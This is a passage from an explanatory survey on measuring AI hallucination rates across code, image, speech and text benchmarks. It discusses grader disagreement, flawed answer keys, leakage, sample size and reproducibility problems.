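The best of these models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. The clearer change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now performs about as well as the commercial ones. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, since Spracklen's team published them in January 2025.

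Measured rates depend on how the code is checked. An earlier version of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which fell by about a fifth after he corrected the method. The most common mistake was counting correct code as an error. For example, a Python programmer installs the package PyYAML but writes "import yaml" to use it, so a program that looks up every imported name can raise a false alarm.

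All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. So far, few people seem to have registered such names. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 39% of the packages named by a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not exist, and 49% of those named for Rust. Spracklen and colleagues had measured 13.6% for what appears to be the same model. The newer paper added harder languages, but its rates for Python and JavaScript alone were still 36% and 30%, so differences in the prompts or counting rules must account for much of the gap.

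Checking package names against a registry also catches only one kind of error in code. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) analyzed generated code manually and found that it frequently conflicted with what the user had asked for. Such code may not do what the user wanted even if every package and function it uses is real.

### Objects, attributes and relations

Researchers studying image descriptions first looked at invented objects and later at two subtler kinds of error. If a photograph shows a brown dog on a sofa, a description that mentions a cat contains an object error. Calling the dog white is an attribute error, and putting it under the sofa is a relation error.

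The two most common tests, CHAIR and POPE, cover only objects. CHAIR, from 2018, checks the objects that a model mentions when it describes a picture freely. It has a rate per object and a rate per caption:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), instead uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Here is how an imaginary model might do on one photograph.

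| Object | In the photo | In the model's caption | Answer to "Is there one?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fork | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bottle | No | No | Yes |
| Car | No | No | No |

The caption mentions four objects, one of which is not in the image, so the CHAIR rate per object is 25%. Four of the six POPE answers are right, so the accuracy is 67%. The mistake about the bottle affects only POPE, because the caption never mentions a bottle. If the model had written just "a table and a chair", its CHAIR rate would have been zero and its POPE score would have been the same.

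If the model then describes a second photograph by naming two objects, both of which are present, the rate per object falls to one in six, or 17%, while the rate per caption is one in two, or 50%.

POPE was designed to avoid CHAIR's sensitivity to the instructions and its bias toward short captions. Caption length can have a large effect on CHAIR scores. *One Token, Two Fates* (2026) reports that the model Shikra, with the paper's correction method, had a per-object CHAIR rate of 16.7% with a limit of 64 tokens and 33.4% with a limit of 128.

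POPE's difficulty depends on which absent objects its questions name. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes three ways to choose them. Random selection uses any absent object, popular selection uses objects that are common in the whole collection, and adversarial selection uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A fork is an adversarial choice for a photograph of a table without one, because a model that has learned to associate forks with tables may still answer yes.

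### What the image tests report now

The answers to many POPE questions come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. Some of these labels are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the pictures and found that the ranking of models changed notably.

Label errors matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers marked wrong on POPE, all given by the paper's system after a single look at the picture. With corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions and 56 were real errors. POPE is therefore close to saturation for good systems, and small differences between top scores may reflect label errors.

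Papers from late 2026 still often report results of these tests on old models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) applies a new correction method to LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, and reports per-object CHAIR rates of 10.0% and 14.2%. These figures are weak evidence about the image descriptions leading chatbots produce today.

*DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared several correction methods on the same tests. The share of captions with an invented object ranged from 8% for RLAIF-V to 44% for VCD. But RLAIF-V's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of reasoning about pictures, was only 55%, compared with 65% for FINER, which had invented objects in 19% of its captions. A model that rarely invents objects in captions can therefore still answer questions about pictures incorrectly.

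### Prior knowledge and misperception

HallusionBench was built to separate two causes of wrong answers about images. A model may answer from prior knowledge despite what the picture shows, or it may misperceive the picture. If someone recolours a stop sign blue and the model calls it red, prior knowledge is the likely cause. If the model misjudges which of two lines is longer, it has probably misperceived them.

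The test has 346 images and 1,129 questions, grouped so that researchers can compare answers to related questions. A model that gives the same answer about an original picture and an edited one is probably not using the picture. According to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4V got 31% of the question pairs right in the original study, and every other model scored below 16%.

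Models may describe an image even when none is supplied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images in 20 categories without providing the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that test designers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result.

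Some researchers call a description of an image the model never received a "mirage", and use "hallucination" only for false details added to a real input. The distinction helps developers, who could prevent mirages by checking that the upload worked, but it makes no difference to a patient who gets a false diagnosis because a photograph failed to upload.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six widely used image tests. Four leading models still kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, so a correct answer on such a test does not show that the model used the picture.

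For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made 600 pictures that lacked only the detail the prompt asked about, such as the hands of a clock, so any specific answer would be invented. They then varied how forcefully the prompt demanded a specific answer. More pressure did not always produce more inventions in the three small models they tested. In one example, a model shown an illegible access card first responded that it could not read the number. It supplied a complete number when the prompt insisted on a fixed format, but refused again when the prompt became abusive.

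### Invented sentences in transcripts

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, generates transcripts token by token, much as a chatbot writes an answer. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in spring 2023. About 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran everything through Whisper twice, picked out segments where the two versions differed and contained more words than the human transcript, and checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed roughly that and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The second run added a different sentence, about egg wash.

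This happened in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses any invented sentence that Whisper produced both times. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because they added violence, made-up names or illnesses, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" that suggest a broadcaster is speaking.

Hallucinations appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses probably explain much of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Hallucinations were also more common in segments with a larger share of silence, even after the researchers controlled for aphasia.

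When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, OpenAI's Whisper still produced hallucinations on only 12 of the 187 segments. Five rival companies' services produced none on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the rivals because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had already hallucinated.

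### Why word error rate hides the problem

Developers usually judge speech recognisers by word error rate, which counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words ($S$, $I$ and $D$) and divides by the number of words spoken, $N$:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+I+D}{N}$$

In the peanut butter segment, Whisper substituted two words and inserted nine, so the word error rate is 11/6, or 183%. In a 1,000-word interview, however, the nine invented words would add less than one percentage point, the same as nine harmless errors. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a hallucination rate as well. For a silent recording, the word error rate is undefined because $N$, the number of words spoken, is zero.

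### Recordings without speech

Researchers who test speech recognisers on silence, music or noise count the share of recordings for which the recogniser produces any text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) gives the share that produced words and the share that produced any output, even a lone full stop. The table compares a standard Whisper model with a version that another developer tuned on Malay speech and audio without speech.

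| Audio | Whisper large-v3: words, any output | Malay version: words, any output |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (42 clips) | 62%, 100% | 17%, 17% |
| Music (600 clips) | 97%, 100% | 31%, 32% |
| Other sounds (1,168 clips) | 90%, 100% | 9%, 9% |

Other measurements of the same Whisper model differ widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper produced text for 40% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 87%, ranging from 74% to 95% across collections of sounds.

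The Malay version writes words much less often, but it also misses real speech. It recovered 41% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 70% for the standard model, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated words. Similarly, a chatbot can avoid false answers by refusing easy questions. Zolkepli reduced both errors by training Whisper on silent clips and on recordings of a voice saying the phrases the model tends to invent. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

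He also shows that the problem can look small when the audio has been cut to the speech. He searched collections of audio for clear failures and found them in 55% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, but in only 0.4% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of speech cut from podcasts and videos. Koenecke and colleagues' segments were also cut to single utterances, which probably helped keep their rate low.

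Newer speech recognisers from developers other than OpenAI also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of noise recordings, and FunASR did so for 29%.

### How surveys extend the text categories

The main categories of text hallucination also apply to other media, with the picture or recording replacing the source document. Cui and colleagues define visual hallucination as content that contradicts the image or lacks support from it, which matches the older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Code researchers also use the text category for factual errors. Spracklen and colleagues call an invented software package fact-conflicting, and *PackMonitor* (2026) classifies it as a factuality hallucination.

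Errors in image descriptions can also be classified by whether the model got an object, an attribute or a relation wrong. If a model puts a dog in the wrong place, for example, that is both a relation error and an intrinsic hallucination. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its categories on cognitive science, drawing parallels between models' errors and human errors in processing language. The survey covers text models and models that combine text with images or other media.

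*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* classifies hallucinations only for models that produce text, whatever their input. It discusses how to measure hallucinations in generated images but does not classify them.

### Can a generated picture hallucinate?

That survey has a gap because a picture doesn't have to be a claim about the world. A description of a photograph can be wrong about what the photograph shows, but if a user asks for a picture of a dragon and gets one, nothing in it is false.

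The word "hallucination" fits better when the user has set a standard. A picture of four cups is unfaithful to a request for three, which text researchers would call an ignored instruction. A diagram of the human heart with five chambers is a factual error, because a student will use it to learn how the heart is built. In video, movement can also be checked. A glass that falls upward breaks the laws of physics, which is an error in a simulated experiment but not in a cartoon.

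Sharpening a blurred photograph is the hardest case. Computing first used the word "hallucination" for this task, and meant it as praise. The software has to invent detail, which most people will welcome in a holiday picture. If the police are trying to read a car's number plate, the same invented detail becomes false evidence. The pixels may be identical in both cases, so a grader can't decide from the picture alone whether it contains a hallucination.

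## Why can two published rates rarely be compared?

Two published hallucination rates may differ because one model errs more often or because the researchers measured errors differently. Test settings can change a rate greatly. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of a set of questions about chess positions wrong with reasoning switched on and 48% wrong with it off. The answer key, the choice of questions, the grader and the sample size also affect the rate.

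### Wrong or contested reference answers

TruthfulQA, a 2022 test, consists of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Researchers usually run it as a multiple-choice test in which the model writes nothing, and a program selects the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Bang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B this way, then had it write out its answers and examined the questions it had failed. More than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

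One reason is that a model may assign a higher probability to a false option if it sounds more like the model's usual writing than the true one does. The answer key also has problems. One question asks who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", and the correct answer in the key is that nobody knows. Llama lost the point for replying that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud, though there is no solid evidence that he said it. Another question asks where in Asia "weed" is legal, and the correct answer in the key is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. But the question doesn't mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out. For some questions, the only answer counted as correct is a refusal such as "I have no comment".

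SimpleQA also has problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and recorded the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
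| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Dealing with the conflicting sources and the overly exact numbers raised the score by 4.4 points, and choosing the hardest questions then lowered it by 2.8. The final score is almost the same as the original only because these changes largely cancelled out.

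The near-duplicates included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that had learned those dates could gain 2.7 percentage points in accuracy on the original test without knowing more about anything else. Haas and colleagues work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on their version, but it had also come first on the original.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

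Test designers often keep only difficult questions, so that scores leave room for improvement. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%, as the test's designers intended. For the memory test in Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users but then removed the easy ones, so the error rate doesn't estimate how often those users get false answers.

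The last step in the table shows how strong this effect can be. Haas and colleagues discarded 73 questions, all of which the leading models had answered correctly. If we treat Gemini's score as plain accuracy, it answered about 627 of the original 1,073 questions correctly. Without those 73, it has 554 correct answers out of 1,000, or 55.4%, close to the published 55.6%.

Question selection can also change how models rank. Suppose two models each answer half of a large set of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the designer keeps only the questions that the first model fails, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%. Real filters are less extreme but still disadvantage the models used for filtering. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly,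 so those three models probably score lower on the new test than equally knowledgeable models would.

### Questions that leak into training data

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training may repeat the answers it saw. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated partly for this reason. Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so it is hard for them to tell how much this leakage lowers its error rate.

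An indirect check for leakage is to compare scores on public questions with scores on private ones of the same kind. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. Net scores on the two sets correlated at 0.991, and scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, so there was no sign of leakage. But the company had just removed the 600 questions it published in 2025, and the models had probably had little chance to train on the new public set. The comparison will be more useful for future models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be a likely explanation.

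### Automatic graders that disagree with people

Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the reference answer is "Ernest Hemingway". A model replies, "The novel was written by the American author Ernest Hemingway in 1952." Two of its twelve words match, for a score of 0.29, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "Ernest Rutherford" scores 0.5 and passes.

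*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 answers that three people had graded. Both methods flagged 96% of the wrong answers. But the graders considered only 40% of the answers flagged by ROUGE to be wrong, compared with 74% of those flagged by the judge model. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers.

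The choice of grader also affects research on detectors, which are programs that try to flag hallucinations, often from signs that the model is uncertain. Researchers score a detector by the probability that it gives a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On answers by the model Mistral 7B to real Google queries, a detector called eRank scored 0.925 and came first of six when the answers were labelled using ROUGE. With the judge model's labels, it scored 0.678, and Semantic Entropy moved from fourth place to first with 0.729. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from a detector that fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the drop by the new score, whereas the usual method of dividing by the old score gives 31%.

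Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some sophisticated detectors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a crude comparison of texts, with no access to the model, could detect hallucinations almost perfectly in widely used test collections because of how the collections had been built. Under controlled conditions, most established detectors did little better than chance. Even without such flaws, a ranking of detectors may not transfer to another task. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of uncertainty and found that their ranking varied substantially between tasks and models.

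Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a wider range of automatic graders on dialogue and question answering. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, agreed well with human labels on three sets of dialogue, scoring 0.74 to 0.83, but scored 0.49 and 0.53 on two sets from another collection, about the level of random guessing. GPT-4 was the best grader on average, at 0.74, though not on every set. Two other graders labelled every response in some sets as hallucinated. Because most of those responses were hallucinated, these two appeared to agree with the better graders.

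The graders also ranked the models differently. Google's Gemma models often abstained, and one word-similarity measure gave them low scores because their replies did not resemble the reference text. Critic and GPT-4 gave them high scores because an abstention contains nothing false.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Judge models are usually better than word overlap, but they differ greatly from one another. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a biography of himself and marked the errors by hand. He then gave five judge models a list of the false statements he had found and asked which of these each biography contained. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. Three quarters of the matches GPT-4o-mini reported were wrong, even though it only had to compare the text with a list. In the FACTS document test, switching between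 two stronger judges would have changed the share of responses rated ungrounded from 23% to 36%.

Let $r$ be a model's true hallucination rate, $s$ the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. A model with a true rate of 40% gets a measured rate of 39%, which is nearly right. A model with a true rate of 1% gets 5.9%, and one with a true rate of 4% gets 8.4%. The 4% model hallucinates four times as often as the 1% model, but its measured rate is only 1.4 times as high. A moderately good judge can therefore separate bad models from good ones but is poorly suited to ranking the best.

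Some answers are hard for any judge to grade. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's judge grade the same responses ten times each and examined those that received different grades. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The answer key gives 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. The key gives seven, but a model replied that the series gives no exact number. One grader could treat that reply as an abstention and another as an error, and the choice changes both the number of errors and the number of attempted answers.

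A judge might also favour models from its own developer. Neither *The Illusion of Progress* nor Kulkarni and colleagues set out to test for this. Harvey's legal test and the FACTS document test reduce this risk by using judges from more than one company.

### Disagreement between people

Researchers check judge models against people, who also disagree with one another. The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* had high but imperfect agreement on short factual answers (a kappa of 0.80). The two postgraduates who checked claims for Fan and colleagues disagreed about whether a source supported the claim in 7.5% of cases. A difference of two or three percentage points between models can therefore be smaller than the disagreement between careful human graders.

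Monperrus avoids this problem by asking about his own life, which he knows better than anyone. Even so, he puts the number of false statements by GPT-4 at eight in his text and seven in his table.

### Prompts, tools and reasoning effort

A model's hallucination rate can depend on the tools and instructions it was tested with. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard, and one extra instruction more than halved GPT-4o's rate of repeating invented medical details.

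Reasoning can have an even larger effect. The chess figures for GPT-5.5 come from *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), which tests models in simulated worlds. The difference is partly due to token limits, since models without reasoning had at most 256 tokens for an answer, while models with reasoning had about 16,000 more.

In the same test, hallucination rates varied with the format of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 19% when a program described a small grid-shaped world as a list of objects, and 40% when the program drew the world in text characters. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, the rates were 1% and 3%, respectively.

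### Models that change behind the same name

Developers can alter or withdraw a model at any time, so a published rate may describe a version that no longer exists. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows this with a test of bias rather than hallucination. Language models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the study. The fourth had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was about a fifth smaller. Developers' notice periods for such changes ranged from none to six months.

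Open models are safer in this respect, because anyone who downloads the weights can keep them. But many researchers use open models through a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models on one such service by how consistently they identified the parts of a prompt. Within ten weeks, the service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody could repeat the study there as designed.

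Even a single study may test its models months apart. Monperrus queried his models between April 2025 and February 2026, so the newest ones had more chance to learn about him from recent web pages.

### Small samples

Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers to 100 questions drawn at random from a larger set. Its measured rate is 10%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.059$$

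With 10 errors in 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The Wilson method, which works better with few errors, gives 5.5% to 17.4%. With 100 errors in 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval narrows to between 8.3% and 12.0%.

Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. If one model makes 10 errors on 100 questions and a second makes 16 on another 100, the difference is 6 points with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the two may be equally good. Telling a 10% rate from a 12% rate takes roughly 1,900 questions for each model. Fewer may be enough if both models answer the same questions, because researchers can then look at the questions that only one model got wrong.

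These intervals assume that the questions are independent, but the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities aren't, so they carry less information than 119 unrelated questions would. The intervals also don't account for errors from faulty answer keys and biased judges, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

Monperrus's test has a single prompt, which asks for a biography, and 13 models made no errors on it. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and all are true, the model's error rate could still be as high as 14%. Length also varied: GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, which was eight times as long, and made at least ten. GPT-4o-mini made no errors and the newer GPT-5.1 made two, but this is very weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini is more reliable.

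Sarkar measured how stable a ranking from a small sample is by drawing new samples from his 22 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and ranking the models again each time. The two least consistent models kept their places in 99% and 86% of these samples. The top two kept theirs in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Readers could therefore use the table to identify the worst model but not the best. The top-ranked model had completed only three prompts. Two reasonable rules for combining repeated runs also changed the results for four of the eight models.

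### How the same models rank on four tests

The clearest comparison across tests uses four models from 2024, because Bang and colleagues ran them on all three parts of HalluLens and also quoted the models' results from Vectara's original leaderboard. All four columns show error rates, and the ranks compare only these four models.

| Model | Vectara: flawed summaries | LongWiki: unsupported claims | PreciseWikiQA: wrong over attempted answers | NonExistentRefusal: invented things accepted as real |
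|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% (1st) | 29% (1st) | 45% (2nd) | 42% (4th) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% (2nd) | 43% (2nd) | 27% (1st) | 7% (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% (3rd) | 48% (3rd) | 50% (4th) | 41% (3rd) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% (4th) | 55% (4th) | 48% (3rd) | 13% (2nd) |

GPT-4o is the best of the four models at summarising a supplied article and at writing long answers about fairly well-known subjects, but it comes last on questions about invented animals and shops because it rarely abstains. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, has the opposite profile. It refused 83% of the PreciseWikiQA questions, all of which have answers, but its frequent refusals also put it second when the right response is to abstain. Llama 3.3 70B refuses far less often than the older Llama models and accepts many more invented things as real.

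The ranking of newer models also depends on the test and its conditions. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model remembers. But it had not made the top 25 on Vectara's new articles, which are used to test whether a model keeps to a given text.

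### Why an "overall hallucination rate" has no clear meaning

A model's hallucination rate depends on how it is measured, though press reports sometimes give a single figure as if it were fixed. GPT-5's published rates range from about 1% to 82%, and both figures can be right. Fan and colleagues report the lowest, around 1% for the GPT-5 family, on LongFact, which tests long answers on well-documented topics. The highest comes from AA-Omniscience, where the hallucination rate is calculated only over the hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

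Averaging several tests doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the weights. If Vectara's summaries and the questions about invented things count equally, GPT-4o has an overall rate of 21.9% and Llama 3.1 405B has one of 5.4%. If summaries get 95% of the weight, the rates are 3.5% and 4.0%, so GPT-4o has the lower rate. The order changes at about 94%. A company that uses a model only to summarise reports and a student who asks it about obscure species should use different weights.

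Lamba and colleagues point out that most benchmarks cover a single kind of task. The SimpleQA paper leaves open whether a model that improves on short factual questions also becomes more accurate in long answers. Anyone who reports a SimpleQA score as a general hallucination rate is assuming that it does.

### Simulated worlds with known facts

HalluWorld, released in May 2026, avoids some of these problems by testing models in worlds whose facts a computer controls. It applies the definition with a reference world and a conflict policy that two of its lead researchers had proposed earlier. A false claim about the simulated world is a hallucination. There are three kinds of world:

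- In small grid worlds, a model has to keep track of objects, doors, fire and floods. This part has 839 questions on 33 levels. Some levels contain notice boards that contradict what the model has observed, and the conflict policy is that observation prevails.
- In chess, a program takes a position from a real puzzle, plays 14 random legal moves and asks about the result, for example whether one piece can capture another. This part has 350 questions.
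- In recorded computer sessions, a model reads up to 60,000 characters of commands and output and answers questions about files and events. This part has 529 questions based on 110 software tasks.

The questions test whether a model can read what it is shown, remember earlier states, predict the effects of an action, combine information, or recognise that it can't know the answer. Chess has no questions of the last kind because the board shows everything. A program checks each answer against fixed rules, so no judge model is needed.

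| Model | Grid worlds | Chess | Computer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o4-mini | 7.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

The ranking of models changes even within one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 does slightly better than o4-mini in the grid worlds but much worse at chess. Kimi K2.6 does better than GPT-4o in two of the worlds and worse in the third.

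The best models rarely misread something directly in view, but they have more trouble predicting what will happen next. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 with reasoning was wrong on 0.4% of the questions about what it could see and 25% of those about causes and effects. How reliably models abstained depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.5 almost always abstained on unanswerable questions in the grid worlds, but it gave a definite answer to 23% of those about computer sessions.

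Because the researchers control each world, they can change one thing at a time. In one level, they added a notice board that stated the rules correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 28% to 42%. This increase would have been hard to discover with ordinary questions.

A simulated world doesn't guarantee a perfect answer key, though. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions about computer sessions from file system records and also judged whether each one had a clear answer, so its mistakes could have entered the test. The results also depend on a broad definition. HalluWorld counts a miscalculated chess position as a hallucination, while Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors. A model's skill at tracking pieces on a board is also weak evidence of whether it will invent a dissertation title.

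### New questions, private questions and stated standards

Bang and colleagues prevent leakage another way, by writing new questions for each evaluation. Over three rounds of their PreciseWikiQA test, a model's results had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. The test is therefore fairly stable, but a difference of a point or two between models means little. Bang and colleagues did not extend the method to questions about supplied documents, because a language model that writes the answer key could misread the document too.

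Private questions also prevent leakage, at least until someone sends them to a developer's servers to run the test. But outsiders can't check the answer key. Bang and colleagues found the faults in TruthfulQA, and Haas and colleagues found those in SimpleQA, only because both tests are public. A company can publish a sample of its questions, as Artificial Analysis does, but readers still have to trust that the rest are equally good.

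Stating the reference and the conflict policy takes little effort and would make each rate easier to interpret, but rates measured against different references still wouldn't be comparable.

### What a published rate should state

Sarkar recommends publishing the raw outputs, the date of measurement and the stability of any ranking. To be usable, a hallucination rate needs at least the following details:

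- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and token limits;
- the number of questions, their source, whether they are public, and which models' failures influenced the selection;
- the reference, and which source prevails if two conflict;
- the unit counted, the denominator, and the treatment of abstentions and unverifiable claims;
- the grader, and how often it agreed with people on outputs of the same kind;
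- the margin of error, and how much the result varied between runs;
- the model's accuracy on the same questions or, for summaries, how much of the source they covered.
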